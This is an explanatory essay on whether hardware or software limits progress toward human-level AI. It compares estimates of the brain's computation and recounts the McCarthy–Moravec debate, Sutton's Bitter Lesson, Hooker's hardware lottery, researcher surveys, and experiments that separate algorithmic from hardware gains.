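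The figures are rough even for estimates of this kind. Carlsmith pointed out that the roadmap's figure of 10^18 for spiking neurons doesn't match the method it uses elsewhere, which multiplies 10^15 parts by 10 FLOP and 1,000 steps per second and would give 10^19.

Simulations give some support to the spiking figure. In 2009 an IBM team simulating cortex estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 10^18 FLOP/s. Izhikevich thought his model would need about a million processors running at 384 gigahertz, or roughly 4 × 10^17 clock ticks per second. The neuroscientist Henry Markram has estimated 10^18 for a very detailed simulation and 4 × 10^29 for one that includes every molecule.

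In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, most participants expected the necessary detail to lie somewhere between spiking neurons and full chemistry. The estimates for those two levels differ by a factor of ten million, and people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are not a typical sample of neuroscientists. They were also considering what it takes to copy a brain, whereas Carlsmith asked what it takes to match its performance. If a program can match a person's performance without copying the neurons, the figures above 10^18 matter only for copying a brain.

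### When hardware caught up

In 2008, IBM's Roadrunner at Los Alamos National Laboratory became the first supercomputer to pass 10^15 FLOP/s on the standard benchmark. It cost about $100 million and used 2.3 megawatts, more power than 100,000 brains. By 2022, a single Nvidia H100 accelerator had about the same speed, cost roughly $30,000 and used 700 watts, as much as 35 brains.

This comparison overstates the newer machine's advantage because the two figures are for numbers of different precision. Roadrunner's benchmark used 64-bit numbers, which suit physics, while the H100's 10^15 operations per second is for 16-bit numbers. The H100 performs less than a tenth as many operations per second with 64-bit numbers, and twice as many with 8-bit numbers. The lower precision may be enough to imitate a brain. Measurements put the strength of a synapse at about 5 bits or less, and Carlsmith guessed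 that 8 bits would be adequate.

Whether the brain is still more energy-efficient than an H100 depends on the estimate of the brain's speed. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain would do 35 times as much computation per watt. At 10^17 it would do 3,500 times as much, but at 10^13 the H100 would do about three times as much as the brain.

In 2015, Grace calculated the hourly cost of renting computing power equivalent to a brain's. The table extends her calculation to 2025, when an H100 rented for roughly $2 an hour.

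| Estimate | FLOP/s | Cost per hour, 2015 | Cost per hour, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10^13 | $3 | 6 cents |
| Carlsmith | 10^15 | $100 | $2 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | $1,000 | $20 |
| Roadmap, spiking neurons | 10^18 | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| Roadmap, electrical behaviour | 10^22 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Roadmap, chemistry | 10^25 | $1 trillion | $20 billion |

Grace calculated that, if Moravec was right, hardware had become cheaper by about 2009 than a worker paid $100 an hour. Moravec expected suitable machines in the 2020s, largely because he thought a robot's "brain" would have to cost about $1,000 to make economic sense. Grace couldn't see why, since a machine that did a person's job for three years would be worth about $1 million.

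Grace also pointed out that if people knew hardware had already passed human level and nothing much had happened, they could rule out the idea that hardware was overwhelmingly important. In 2015 she couldn't draw that conclusion, because estimates for the date of human-level hardware spanned about half a century.

An AI Impacts estimate, published in 2017 and last updated in 2020, gave a 30 per cent chance that human-level hardware had already arrived, a 45 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2040 and a 25 per cent chance that it would take longer. AI Impacts assumed that a machine could cost as much as a person earning $100 an hour around the clock for three years, or $2.6 million. It divided its estimate of the brain's computation by this price to get a target of 0.4 to 13 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. Cheap hardware in 2017 offered 0.03 to 3 × 10^10, so the two ranges overlapped.

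Hardware has since moved well into the target range. An H100 at $30,000 offers about 3.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. The newer B200, at roughly $40,000 and using 8-bit numbers, offers about 11 × 10^10, close to the top of that range. By AI Impacts' definition, human-level hardware probably already exists, unless the brain's requirement is closer to the roadmap's higher figures.

These prices cover only the arithmetic. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and storing the strengths of 10^14 synapses at one byte each takes 100,000 gigabytes. Keeping them all in fast memory would take 1,250 H100s, costing about $37 million, even if one H100 could do all the arithmetic. A program that matched the brain's performance without storing every synapse's strength might need much less memory, but nobody can say how much without having the program.

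### Running a program and producing one

All these figures are for running a finished program. Moravec expected training to take much more computing. He imagined factories where machines perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer would train programs and copy them into the robots. The difference was far larger for some later systems. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, played about five million games against itself during training.

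In 2008 the supercomputer Roadrunner had already reached the speed that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match the human brain. But nobody could have written a program that made it work like a human mind, and an estimate of the brain's speed doesn't show how much computing it would have taken to find one.

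## What researchers have argued, and what surveys of them found

In May 1976, 32 years before Roadrunner, Hans Moravec argued in his essay *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* that artificial intelligence would take about a million times the processing power then available. Moravec was a student of John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who gave the field its name. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) replied that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough. He added that with the ideas of the time, even a billion times the power might not be enough.

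McCarthy therefore expected the best possible program to succeed on existing machines, and doubted that existing programs would succeed on much larger ones. These two claims make up the software-gap position, and researchers since then have mostly argued about whether he was right.

### Fast enough already

In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) still thought the computers of 30 years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". Stanford's main machine in the 1970s, a PDP-10, ran just under 1 million instructions per second (MIPS).

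McCarthy's reason was that if a program loses to a person, or needs an enormous amount of computing to keep up, its designers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. In chess, for example, a human player splits a position into parts, studies each one and then considers how they interact. Chess programs looked at the whole board at once, and Deep Blue made up for this with many millions of times as much computation. Extra computation was not enough in Go, where programs were still very bad players in 2007. He called this a "scandalous weakness".

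Chess partly supports McCarthy's view, since Stockfish can match Deep Blue on a 1994 personal computer. Go supports it less. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but its programmers had not worked out how people divide up a Go board. They trained neural networks to judge positions, which took a great deal of computing. McCarthy could have answered that nobody had found an efficient program yet, but he could have said this about any success that used a large machine. Some tasks also need heavy computation however well people understand them. For example, no program can sort a million records with only a thousand comparisons.

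Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, held a weaker version of the view. In an interview with the broadcaster WGBH in about 1990, he said he expected desktop machines to do ten billion operations per second by 2000 or 2010. He wouldn't be surprised if that was enough hardware for everything a brain does, but he thought the software might take another ten or twenty years. By 2007, when such machines were on sale, Foresight Institute's *HEPP human equivalent processing power* reported that Minsky kept insisting that existing processing power was adequate.

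Minsky thought AI lacked common sense. In about 1960, one of his students had written a program that used about a hundred rules and did as well as an average student on part of a calculus exam. Minsky guessed that talking to a small child takes knowledge of perhaps a hundred thousand things, of many different kinds. Most programs represented knowledge in only one way, while people seem to switch between several, and hardly anyone was working on how to combine them. Featherly (2001), in *Snarc-y AI Pioneer Minsky*, reported that Minsky was trying to organise a conference on common-sense reasoning and could not find 20 people to attend. Minsky estimated that human-level AI was between three and 300 years away, depending partly on how many people worked on it.

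In a later talk, *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?*, Minsky complained that no program could tell a dog from a cat. But Philippe Golle had published one in 2008 that was right about 83 per cent of the time, and by early 2014 the best programs were right in almost 99 per cent of cases. Those programs used deep neural networks, trained on graphics chips with large collections of labelled photographs, rather than the managed mixture of methods Minsky had recommended. New software was necessary, as he had said, but researchers also needed far more computing power to produce it than a 1990 desktop machine could supply.

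### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec's attempts to make a robot see had led him to disagree with his adviser, McCarthy. In the early 1970s, Moravec was working on stereo vision, which judges distance by comparing two pictures. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that the PDP-10 computer was far too slow to do even this in real time. He also wrote that McCarthy used to joke that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins, not better computers.

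In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec granted that existing hardware might plausibly be enough for reasoning but called the idea "preposterous for sensing". By his figures, a 1-MIPS machine working at the retina's pace has only one instruction for every ten points in the image, so no program could even read the whole image at that pace.

The objection is much weaker for the imitation game. A fast typist produces about ten characters a second, so the same machine could run 100,000 instructions for each character. McCarthy and Moravec were partly talking about different goals. Turing had noticed that a machine can answer typed questions without being able to see, but a robot needs sight to walk across a room.

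Moravec also had a historical explanation for the slow progress of AI. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but he found that the machines AI researchers ran their programs on hardly changed in speed.

| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
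| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1994 | Not specified | Not specified | 30 MIPS |
| 1998 | Not specified | Not specified | 500 MIPS |

Funding fell and the number of research groups grew, so as hardware got cheaper, researchers bought more computers instead of faster ones. Moravec thought they did this mainly out of necessity, but he also blamed habit and a lingering belief that the early machines should have been powerful enough. If he was right, the software-gap view helped keep its supporters on slow machines, where they could not easily have discovered that they were wrong.

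Moravec's examples of renewed progress after 1990 are mixed evidence that hardware was the bottleneck. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. A 1-MIPS machine with enough memory would have taken 250 weeks, or nearly five years, which is slow but possible. Laboratories had such machines for three decades, so they mainly lacked the program.

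Speech recognition fits his account better. Sphinx II, a 1992 program from Carnegie Mellon University, used a 15-MIPS workstation and another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuits. If this hardware was just fast enough to keep up with a speaker, a 1-MIPS machine would have needed about 19 minutes to process ten seconds of speech. But the program had also learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers, so data had improved along with hardware.

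Chess is the closest thing to a comparison group in Moravec's argument. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and the number of move sequences that programs could examine rose about ten-million-fold in forty years. IBM's first full chess program played very badly in 1958, and by 1997 the company had Deep Blue. The rest of AI worked with 1 MIPS and advanced much less. The comparison is imperfect because chess has exact rules and a clear winner, and it also attracted talented programmers.

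Moravec was also too optimistic about hardware. In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he wrote that computers fell short of intelligent nervous systems by a factor of one million, and suggested that engineers could close the gap in ten years. They did not, and his 1998 estimate for the brain was higher.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew a different lesson from the same history in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers keep trying to build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helps at first, but then progress levels off. Meanwhile computing gets cheaper, and two general methods that can make use of it, learning and search (trying out many possibilities), overtake the hand-built ones. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

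Go is the best example. AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games, and removing that human knowledge made the program stronger. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules, learned by playing against itself, and won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

Deep Blue supports Sutton's argument less clearly. It searched 200 million positions a second, but its builders also gave it a large database of openings and endings and tuned its scoring with help from grandmasters. In vision, the successful networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small detector all over an image, and a person had to think of that idea. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this point about convolution in his reply to Sutton, *A Better Lesson* (2019), and added that people also design the networks and prepare the training data.

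Sutton's advice was to write programs that will improve when computers do. This is advice about software, though it is easy to mistake for the claim that hardware is the bottleneck. A program with a fixed set of rules gives the same answer on a faster machine, only sooner. On his account, more computing is necessary, but it helps only if somebody has found a method that can use it.

Kurzweil similarly agreed, in *One Half an Argument* on Edge, that enough hardware was necessary but not sufficient for human-level AI. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, and the computing a dollar could buy doubled about every year. Over thirty years, that is a 32-fold gain in software productivity and a billionfold gain in hardware. These rates don't show whether hardware or software is the bottleneck, because even programmers who are 32 times as productive can't make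 progress if they don't know what to write.

### From a 1982 chip to a gaming computer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has made a stronger claim than McCarthy's. In a 2021 discussion with the researcher Richard Ngo, he said a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He thought human programmers might eventually do it on a home computer from 1995, but he didn't know whether they would need a hundred years or a thousand.

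Yudkowsky did not work this out in numbers, but it fits his general view that evolution is a wasteful designer. The 286 has two obvious problems. It ran only about two million instructions per second, so Moravec's objection about vision applies to it too, and it could address only 16 megabytes of memory, or about 1.3 × 10^8 bits. That is ten times what Mollica and Piantadosi think a person must learn to know English, but only about an eighth of Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers. The claim about a 1995 computer is harder to refute, mostly because nobody can say what a thousand years of programming would achieve.

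Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work like a brain, took a middle position in 2023. He gave a 75 per cent chance that a human-level AI would run at human speed on one high-end gaming computer of January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, if someone already knew how to build the AI and had spent a few years making it efficient. By "human-level" he meant able to do science as well as John von Neumann, a demanding standard.

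Like Carlsmith, Byrnes treated the brain's own computation as an upper bound. But he thought that 10^13 to 10^14 spikes cross synapses each second, the lower part of Carlsmith's range, and that one FLOP per spike was probably enough, whereas Carlsmith had allowed up to 100. This gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s, roughly what the graphics card can do. Byrnes compared a neuron to a transistor. Predicting everything a transistor does takes a model with dozens of adjustable numbers, but someone who only wants to know what a chip calculates can treat each transistor as a switch.

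He made a similar argument about memory, estimating that the brain holds at most about 10^11 bits of incompressible learned information. That is 12.5 gigabytes, about half of the card's 24.

Byrnes did not expect programmers to beat the brain by a large factor. He wrote that when someone proposes a cleverer design for a mind, he usually finds that brains already use it or something better. He also rejected the idea that evolution gave the brain fine detail that engineers could never copy. In a 2025 essay, he still expected a brain-like method to need far less computing than language models do.

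The figure of one FLOP per spike is the weakest part of the argument. If Eric Jonas's highest guess about the work done in dendrites is right, the program would need a large data centre instead of a gaming computer. Byrnes admitted he was unsure, and the remaining 25 per cent allows for this possibility.

### What the software gap leaves lying around

If the software-gap view is right, every year of better chips adds to the hardware overhang. Its size would depend on whose estimate is right. Dividing an H100 accelerator's 10^15 operations per second by each estimate gives the number of minds its arithmetic units could run at once. The table treats an instruction and a FLOP as equal, which is accurate enough when the estimates differ this much.

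| Estimate of what one mind needs | Operations per second | Minds per H100, counting arithmetic only |
|---|---|---|
| McCarthy: a computer of the 1970s | 10^6 | 1 billion |
| Yudkowsky: a home computer of 1995 | 10^8 | 10 million |
| Minsky: a desktop machine of 2000–2010 | 10^10 | 100,000 |
| Byrnes: a gaming computer of 2023 | 10^14 | 10 |
| Carlsmith: probably enough | 10^15 | 1 |
| Roadmap, spiking neurons | 10^18 | 0.001 |

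Memory limits would reduce the larger numbers. If each mind needs its own copy of Landauer's 10^9 bits, the accelerator's 80 gigabytes can hold only 640 minds rather than a billion. More could fit if they shared most of their knowledge.

Some people conclude that it would be safer to invent human-level AI sooner, while there is less spare hardware for it to spread to. Byrnes thought this argument was weak. If he was right, shops had already sold well over 100,000 cards that could each run such a program, so hurrying could no longer prevent the overhang, though delay could make it larger.

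The overhang would be smaller if the program took a huge machine to train, as current AI does. But a brain that performs 10^14 FLOP/s for thirty years does only about 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025. Byrnes noticed that the ratio of training compute to running compute seems vastly higher for language models than for brains, and he had no good explanation.

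### When the machine picks the idea

Unlike everyone cited so far, Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that hardware and software are not separate inputs, because researchers judge an idea by how well it runs on the machines they have. An idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals.

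Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had invented backpropagation, the usual method for working out how to adjust a network's parameters, by the 1960s, and reinvented it twice by 1988. Convolutional networks date from 1982. Yet most of the field did not see deep networks as promising until about three decades later. She blames the delay largely on ordinary processors, which handle a few complicated instructions at a time and wait for data to arrive from memory. A neural network needs a huge number of simple multiplications that could all happen at once. Engineers had designed graphics chips to do that kind of work for video games, and researchers began using them to train neural networks in the 2000s.

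Software also favoured logic-based AI over neural networks. Students of AI learned Lisp and Prolog, programming languages that handled logical statements well but were clumsy for networks. The special AI computers of the 1980s mostly favoured logic programs too. According to Foresight Institute's account, weak machines also pushed researchers towards methods that ran quickly on a serial processor, whether or not those methods led to progress.

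This is a problem for the first thought experiment, which keeps today's programs and makes the machines larger. If a researcher in 1985 had received a much faster machine of the usual kind, the result would have depended on which programs counted as known. Neural networks were known, but most people had dismissed them after seeing them run on unsuitable hardware. The second experiment has the opposite problem, because the best program that could run on a machine may be one that nobody using it would think of.

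Hooker's history leaves out some of the other reasons deep networks took so long to succeed. By the late 1990s, banks were using convolutional networks on ordinary processors to read millions of cheques, so the networks were commercially useful without graphics chips. ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs on which deep networks proved themselves, only appeared in 2009. Less suitable hardware could also do the job, but it was more expensive. Hooker describes a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats, and a project a year later that solved the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. The hardware lottery therefore works largely by making some ideas too expensive to try, and Hooker admits it is hard to know whether a neglected idea would have succeeded on a different machine.

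She thinks the effect is getting stronger as chips become more specialised. Capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to keep better track of how the parts of an object fit together, ran badly on chips built for standard networks. Developing a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years, so few manufacturers will take the risk for an unproven idea.

### Asking the researchers

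In 2011, Salamon had the impression that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck. In 2015, Grace saw no consensus on how important hardware was. Neither had survey data, but Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts and elsewhere ran a survey in 2016.

The survey went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21 per cent) replied. Most of the questions were about dates, but some asked what percentage of the previous decade's AI progress would have been lost with less of one input. For hardware, respondents were told that the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 20 in ten years and asked to imagine that it had fallen only by a factor of 5. For the other inputs, they were asked to imagine half as much researcher effort, funding, algorithmic progress, or work on training data.

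AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2023 with a much larger group, 2,778 people who had published in six leading venues. In both surveys, researchers thought that cutting any of the inputs, including hardware, would have substantially reduced the decade's progress.

The numbers are hard to interpret. If progress is proportional to the amount of computing a dollar buys, a fivefold fall in cost produces 75 per cent less progress than a twentyfold fall, because it buys a quarter as much computing. If each doubling of computing adds the same amount of progress, the loss is only 46 per cent, because a factor of 5 is about 2.3 doublings and a factor of 20 is about 4.3. If progress rises with the square root of computing, the loss is 50 per cent. Someone who answers "about half" could hold either of the last two views, which imply very different amounts of progress from the next thousandfold increase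 in computing.

The percentages for separate inputs also can't be treated as shares of a total, because the same lost progress may be counted under several inputs. Funding buys computers and pays researchers, and cheaper computing lets researchers test more algorithms. The respondents were also guessing about a hypothetical decade in which computing got only five times cheaper, and their answers may be biased because they built their careers on the methods that succeeded.

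Even an accurate answer would show only how much hardware mattered over the past decade, not what the final obstacle to human-level AI is. A researcher could think that slower hardware would have halved recent progress and still agree with McCarthy that a brilliant enough programmer would not have needed the faster hardware.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence came closer to asking about that obstacle in a poll for a 2025 report. Of 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most tasks. This is an updated version of the second claim McCarthy made in 1976. The poll did not specify how much larger the machines might be, or whether training a familiar kind of network in a new way would count as a current approach.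 AI has advanced a great deal since the poll, so the respondents might answer differently now.

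## Experiments that separate better programs from faster machines

For a single task, researchers can restrict a modern program to the speed of an old machine, or run an old program on a modern one, and see how much of the improvement remains. These experiments only approximate a check of the survey answers, because nobody can rerun the past decade of AI with slower computers.

### Chess programs and logic problems

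In chess's Elo rating system, a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91 per cent. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a sequel to the piece that matched Stockfish with Deep Blue, puts Stockfish 8 at about 3,400 under tournament conditions. With as much computing as a Pentium II home computer of 1997, the program reached about 3,000, some 200 points above Kasparov's rating at the time. The post puts the hardware overhang in chess at about ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

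The test slightly favored the old machines because it gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which almost nobody had in the mid-1990s. It also suited an older style of program. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, chess programs that use neural networks lose more strength on slow hardware.

Tests of old programs on new hardware are rarer than tests of new programs on old hardware. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes a search of a rating list, led by Stockfish 14 at 3,745, that found no old program running on a modern machine. But tests of Houdini 3, a leading program of 2012, show how much speed adds when the program stays the same. Its rating was 2,643 when it could examine 128,000 positions per move and 3,200 when it could examine 32 times as many. The first doubling added 136 points, and the fifth added only 79. If each further doubling added about 83 per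 cent as much as the one before, the rating would never pass about 3,590, however fast the machine. Ratings from different tests aren't strictly comparable, but speed alone might never have taken a 2012 program to the level of Stockfish 14.

In 2020, Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider tested old and new satisfiability solvers, which are programs that determine whether some combination of true and false values makes a long logical formula true. They ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from about 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. Both pairings solved a similar number of problems, so two decades of better programs helped about as much as two decades of faster machines. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

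The relative contributions of programs and hardware vary by task. For planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft to send on a route, better programs made solving them 50 times faster between about 2001 and 2020, and better hardware made it 20 times faster. For simpler problems without that requirement, better programs brought only a 9-fold speedup. Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson compared more than 100 families of algorithms in 2021. On problems with a million items, 30 to 43 per cent had improved faster than hardware, but many had barely improved.

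### A digit reader from 1989

In all these tests, people wrote the programs by hand. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran a similar test with a program that learns. He rebuilt a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from American postal codes. It had 9,760 parameters and was trained on 7,291 small grayscale images. The original data has probably not survived, so Karpathy shrank images from a later collection to the same size.

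Training took three days on a Sun workstation in 1989 and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. The laptop was nearly 3,000 times as fast, but speed alone did not make the network better at reading digits. Karpathy then kept the small network and training set and added modern methods one at a time.

| Version of the network | Errors on 2,007 test digits | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's original | 102 | 5.0% |
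| Karpathy's copy | 82 | 4.1% |
| Copy with a modern way of scoring mistakes in training | 87 | 4.4% |
| The same, with a newer rule for adjusting parameters | 72 | 3.6% |
| The same, also training on slightly shifted images | 43 | 2.2% |
| The same, with simpler units and some of them randomly switched off in training | 32 | 1.6% |
| Copy with seven times the data and no modern methods | 54 | 2.7% |
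| All the modern methods and seven times the data | 24 | 1.25% |

Modern methods cut the errors by about 60 per cent, from 82 to 32. They also made training nearly four times as long, so it would have taken almost 12 days on the Sun workstation. A researcher who knew these methods in 1989 could therefore have used them, so part of the gap was in software.

Finding the methods in 1989 would have been much harder, because LeCun's group would have waited days for each attempt that took Karpathy minutes. Using more data would also have lengthened training. Karpathy's run on 50,000 images showed the network 5 million examples, 30 times as many as the original training, so the Sun workstation would have needed three months. After these changes, Karpathy thought further large gains would take a bigger network, and therefore a bigger computer.

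### Effective compute

To measure how much hardware a better method saves, researchers fix a level of performance and compare how much training compute each method needs to reach it, which error rates don't show. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown made this comparison for image recognition in 2020. They found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, with 1/44 of the training compute.

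Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the usual formula:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency multiplier.

Suppose a laboratory had 10^18 FLOP for a training run in 2012 and 10^20 in 2019. Its physical compute rose a hundredfold. With a multiplier of 44, its effective compute rose 4,400-fold, because matching the 2019 network with 2012 methods would take 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

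Ho and colleagues made the first large estimate for language models, using 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from an equation that predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word-fragment (or token). In simplified form it is

L = A / N^α + B / D^β,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training data, and the other letters are constants. They then assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token count for more every year, at a steady rate, and found the rates that best fitted the data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two gains multiply. If each parameter's worth doubled every 24 months and each token's every 12, effective compute would double every 1 / (1/24 + 1/12) = 8 months.

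Ho and colleagues found a similar result. The compute needed for a given loss halved roughly every eight months (with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months), so the same performance took about a third as much compute each year. Even so, growth in physical compute contributed more to the improvement in language models than better methods did.

The calculation assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. But laboratories with the most computing may also have the best methods, so the effects of the two are hard to separate when neither is controlled. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate of progress could therefore be as much as nine times slower than calculated.

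Later estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's collection of them includes one by Whitfill and two colleagues, one from 2025 by Ho's group, and one by the researcher Aaron Scher.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (with updated data) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho's group, 2025, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
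| Ho's group, 2025, simpler statistical fit | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Scher, 2025, typical result | 16-fold | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 |

Scher picked levels of performance and looked for models that reached them with less and less compute. This requires few assumptions, but there are few models to compare, and a single pair can give an absurd answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall 240-million-fold in a year. Fitting an equation to all the models avoids this problem, but the answer then depends on whether the equation is right.

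The estimates also cover different kinds of work. Ho's 2024 figure covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The later estimates include some of the work that follows, such as training a model to reason before it answers. Distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's output, can also inflate the rate. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of a larger model's performance with about 3 per cent of the training compute, but the 3 per cent leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

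Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. A comparison of GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025, two OpenAI models that used about the same training compute, suggests a lower rate of two- to fivefold a year on a broad multiple-choice exam.

### Taking a language model apart

If methods improved tenfold a year, they would have improved about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two networks don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which changes produced the gains.

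Gundlach and colleagues began with a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. Google researchers introduced Transformers in 2017, and nearly all current language models use them. They compare each token directly with other tokens in the passage. Gundlach's team swapped one component at a time for an older version and measured how much extra compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

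The gains were small. Changing where the network rescales its signals gave the largest, making training 1.87 times as efficient. A newer rule for adjusting parameters gave a factor of 1.67, a newer way of marking each token's position gave 1.44, and a newer formula for each unit's output gave 1.17. Different schedules for the size of the parameter adjustments made almost no difference.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four changes predicts a 3.55-fold gain, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four at once, the model was only 1.33 times less efficient. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might work even worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates what each part contributes.

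They then compared the modern Transformer with the main design it replaced, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. At small scale, switching from the LSTM to the modern Transformer produced a 7.9-fold gain. Including other researchers' estimates for improvements the team had not tested brought the total to about 76-fold. Ho's rate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

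Much of the missing gain appeared when the researchers trained larger versions. For the Transformer, the part of the loss that training can remove fell in proportion to C^−0.093, where C is training compute. For the LSTM, it fell more slowly, as C^−0.067. If a Transformer's compute rises tenfold, an LSTM's must rise by a factor of 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, for the same proportional reduction. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one. By extrapolation, it was about 77-fold at the scale of large models in 2017.

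A change in how developers divided compute between network size and data also mattered more at larger scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers with more compute to spend most of it on making the network bigger. With 100 times the compute, that meant about 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the data. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that both should grow about equally, so each would rise tenfold. The two methods give similar results for small models, but by 2023 the newer one was worth a factor of 3.7.

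Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold at 2023 compute levels. The move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, Chinchilla rebalancing for 3.7, and everything else they counted for about 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes make up 88 per cent of the gain. For a model trained with 10^16 FLOP, the decade's total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to Moore's law over the same period.

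The total is very uncertain because it depends on extending the curves far beyond the experiments. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even when the curves still match the measurements at 10^16 FLOP. These two changes accounted for most of the gain throughout.

### Gains that need both inputs

Hardware and software gains would be easy to separate if a better method always saved the same proportion of compute. Suppose a laboratory trains LSTMs, and switching to a Transformer on its present machine would be equivalent to having eight times the compute. If that proportion held on a machine with 100 times the compute, making both changes should be equivalent to having 800 times the compute.

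With the measured exponents, raising the Transformer's compute 100-fold is equivalent to raising an LSTM's about 600-fold. Combined with the switch from an LSTM to a Transformer, it is equivalent to raising the LSTM's compute about 4,800-fold. The extra factor of six comes from making both changes, and there is no natural way to credit it to either the method or the machine.

This also makes the two thought experiments harder to apply. A researcher with a 2005 computer and a perfect description of the Transformer would have gained fairly little, while one with a 2023 data centre and only LSTMs would have wasted most of its power. Hooker's hardware lottery concerned whether an idea runs well on the available chips, but here an idea can run well on a small machine and still look unimportant.

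The measured rate of progress depends on which method is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains larger models every year with the same method, a mixture-of-experts Transformer, which uses only part of its network for each token. Its efficiency appears to rise 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer, because it is twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at every size.

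### Data, and tests in 2026

Epoch AI thinks this explains part of the measured progress but notes that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude short of the largest models in the analysis. Growth in training compute also can't explain why models kept improving in a year when compute hardly grew. Epoch AI attributes more of that improvement to data. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge objects to calling whatever compute doesn't explain "algorithmic progress", since much of it may be better training text.

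For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a colleague named Han took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained a model from scratch on every combination of recipe and text, using the same compute for each, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. In runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, newer text was worth a factor of 12 over the six years, and newer recipes were worth a factor of 3.7.

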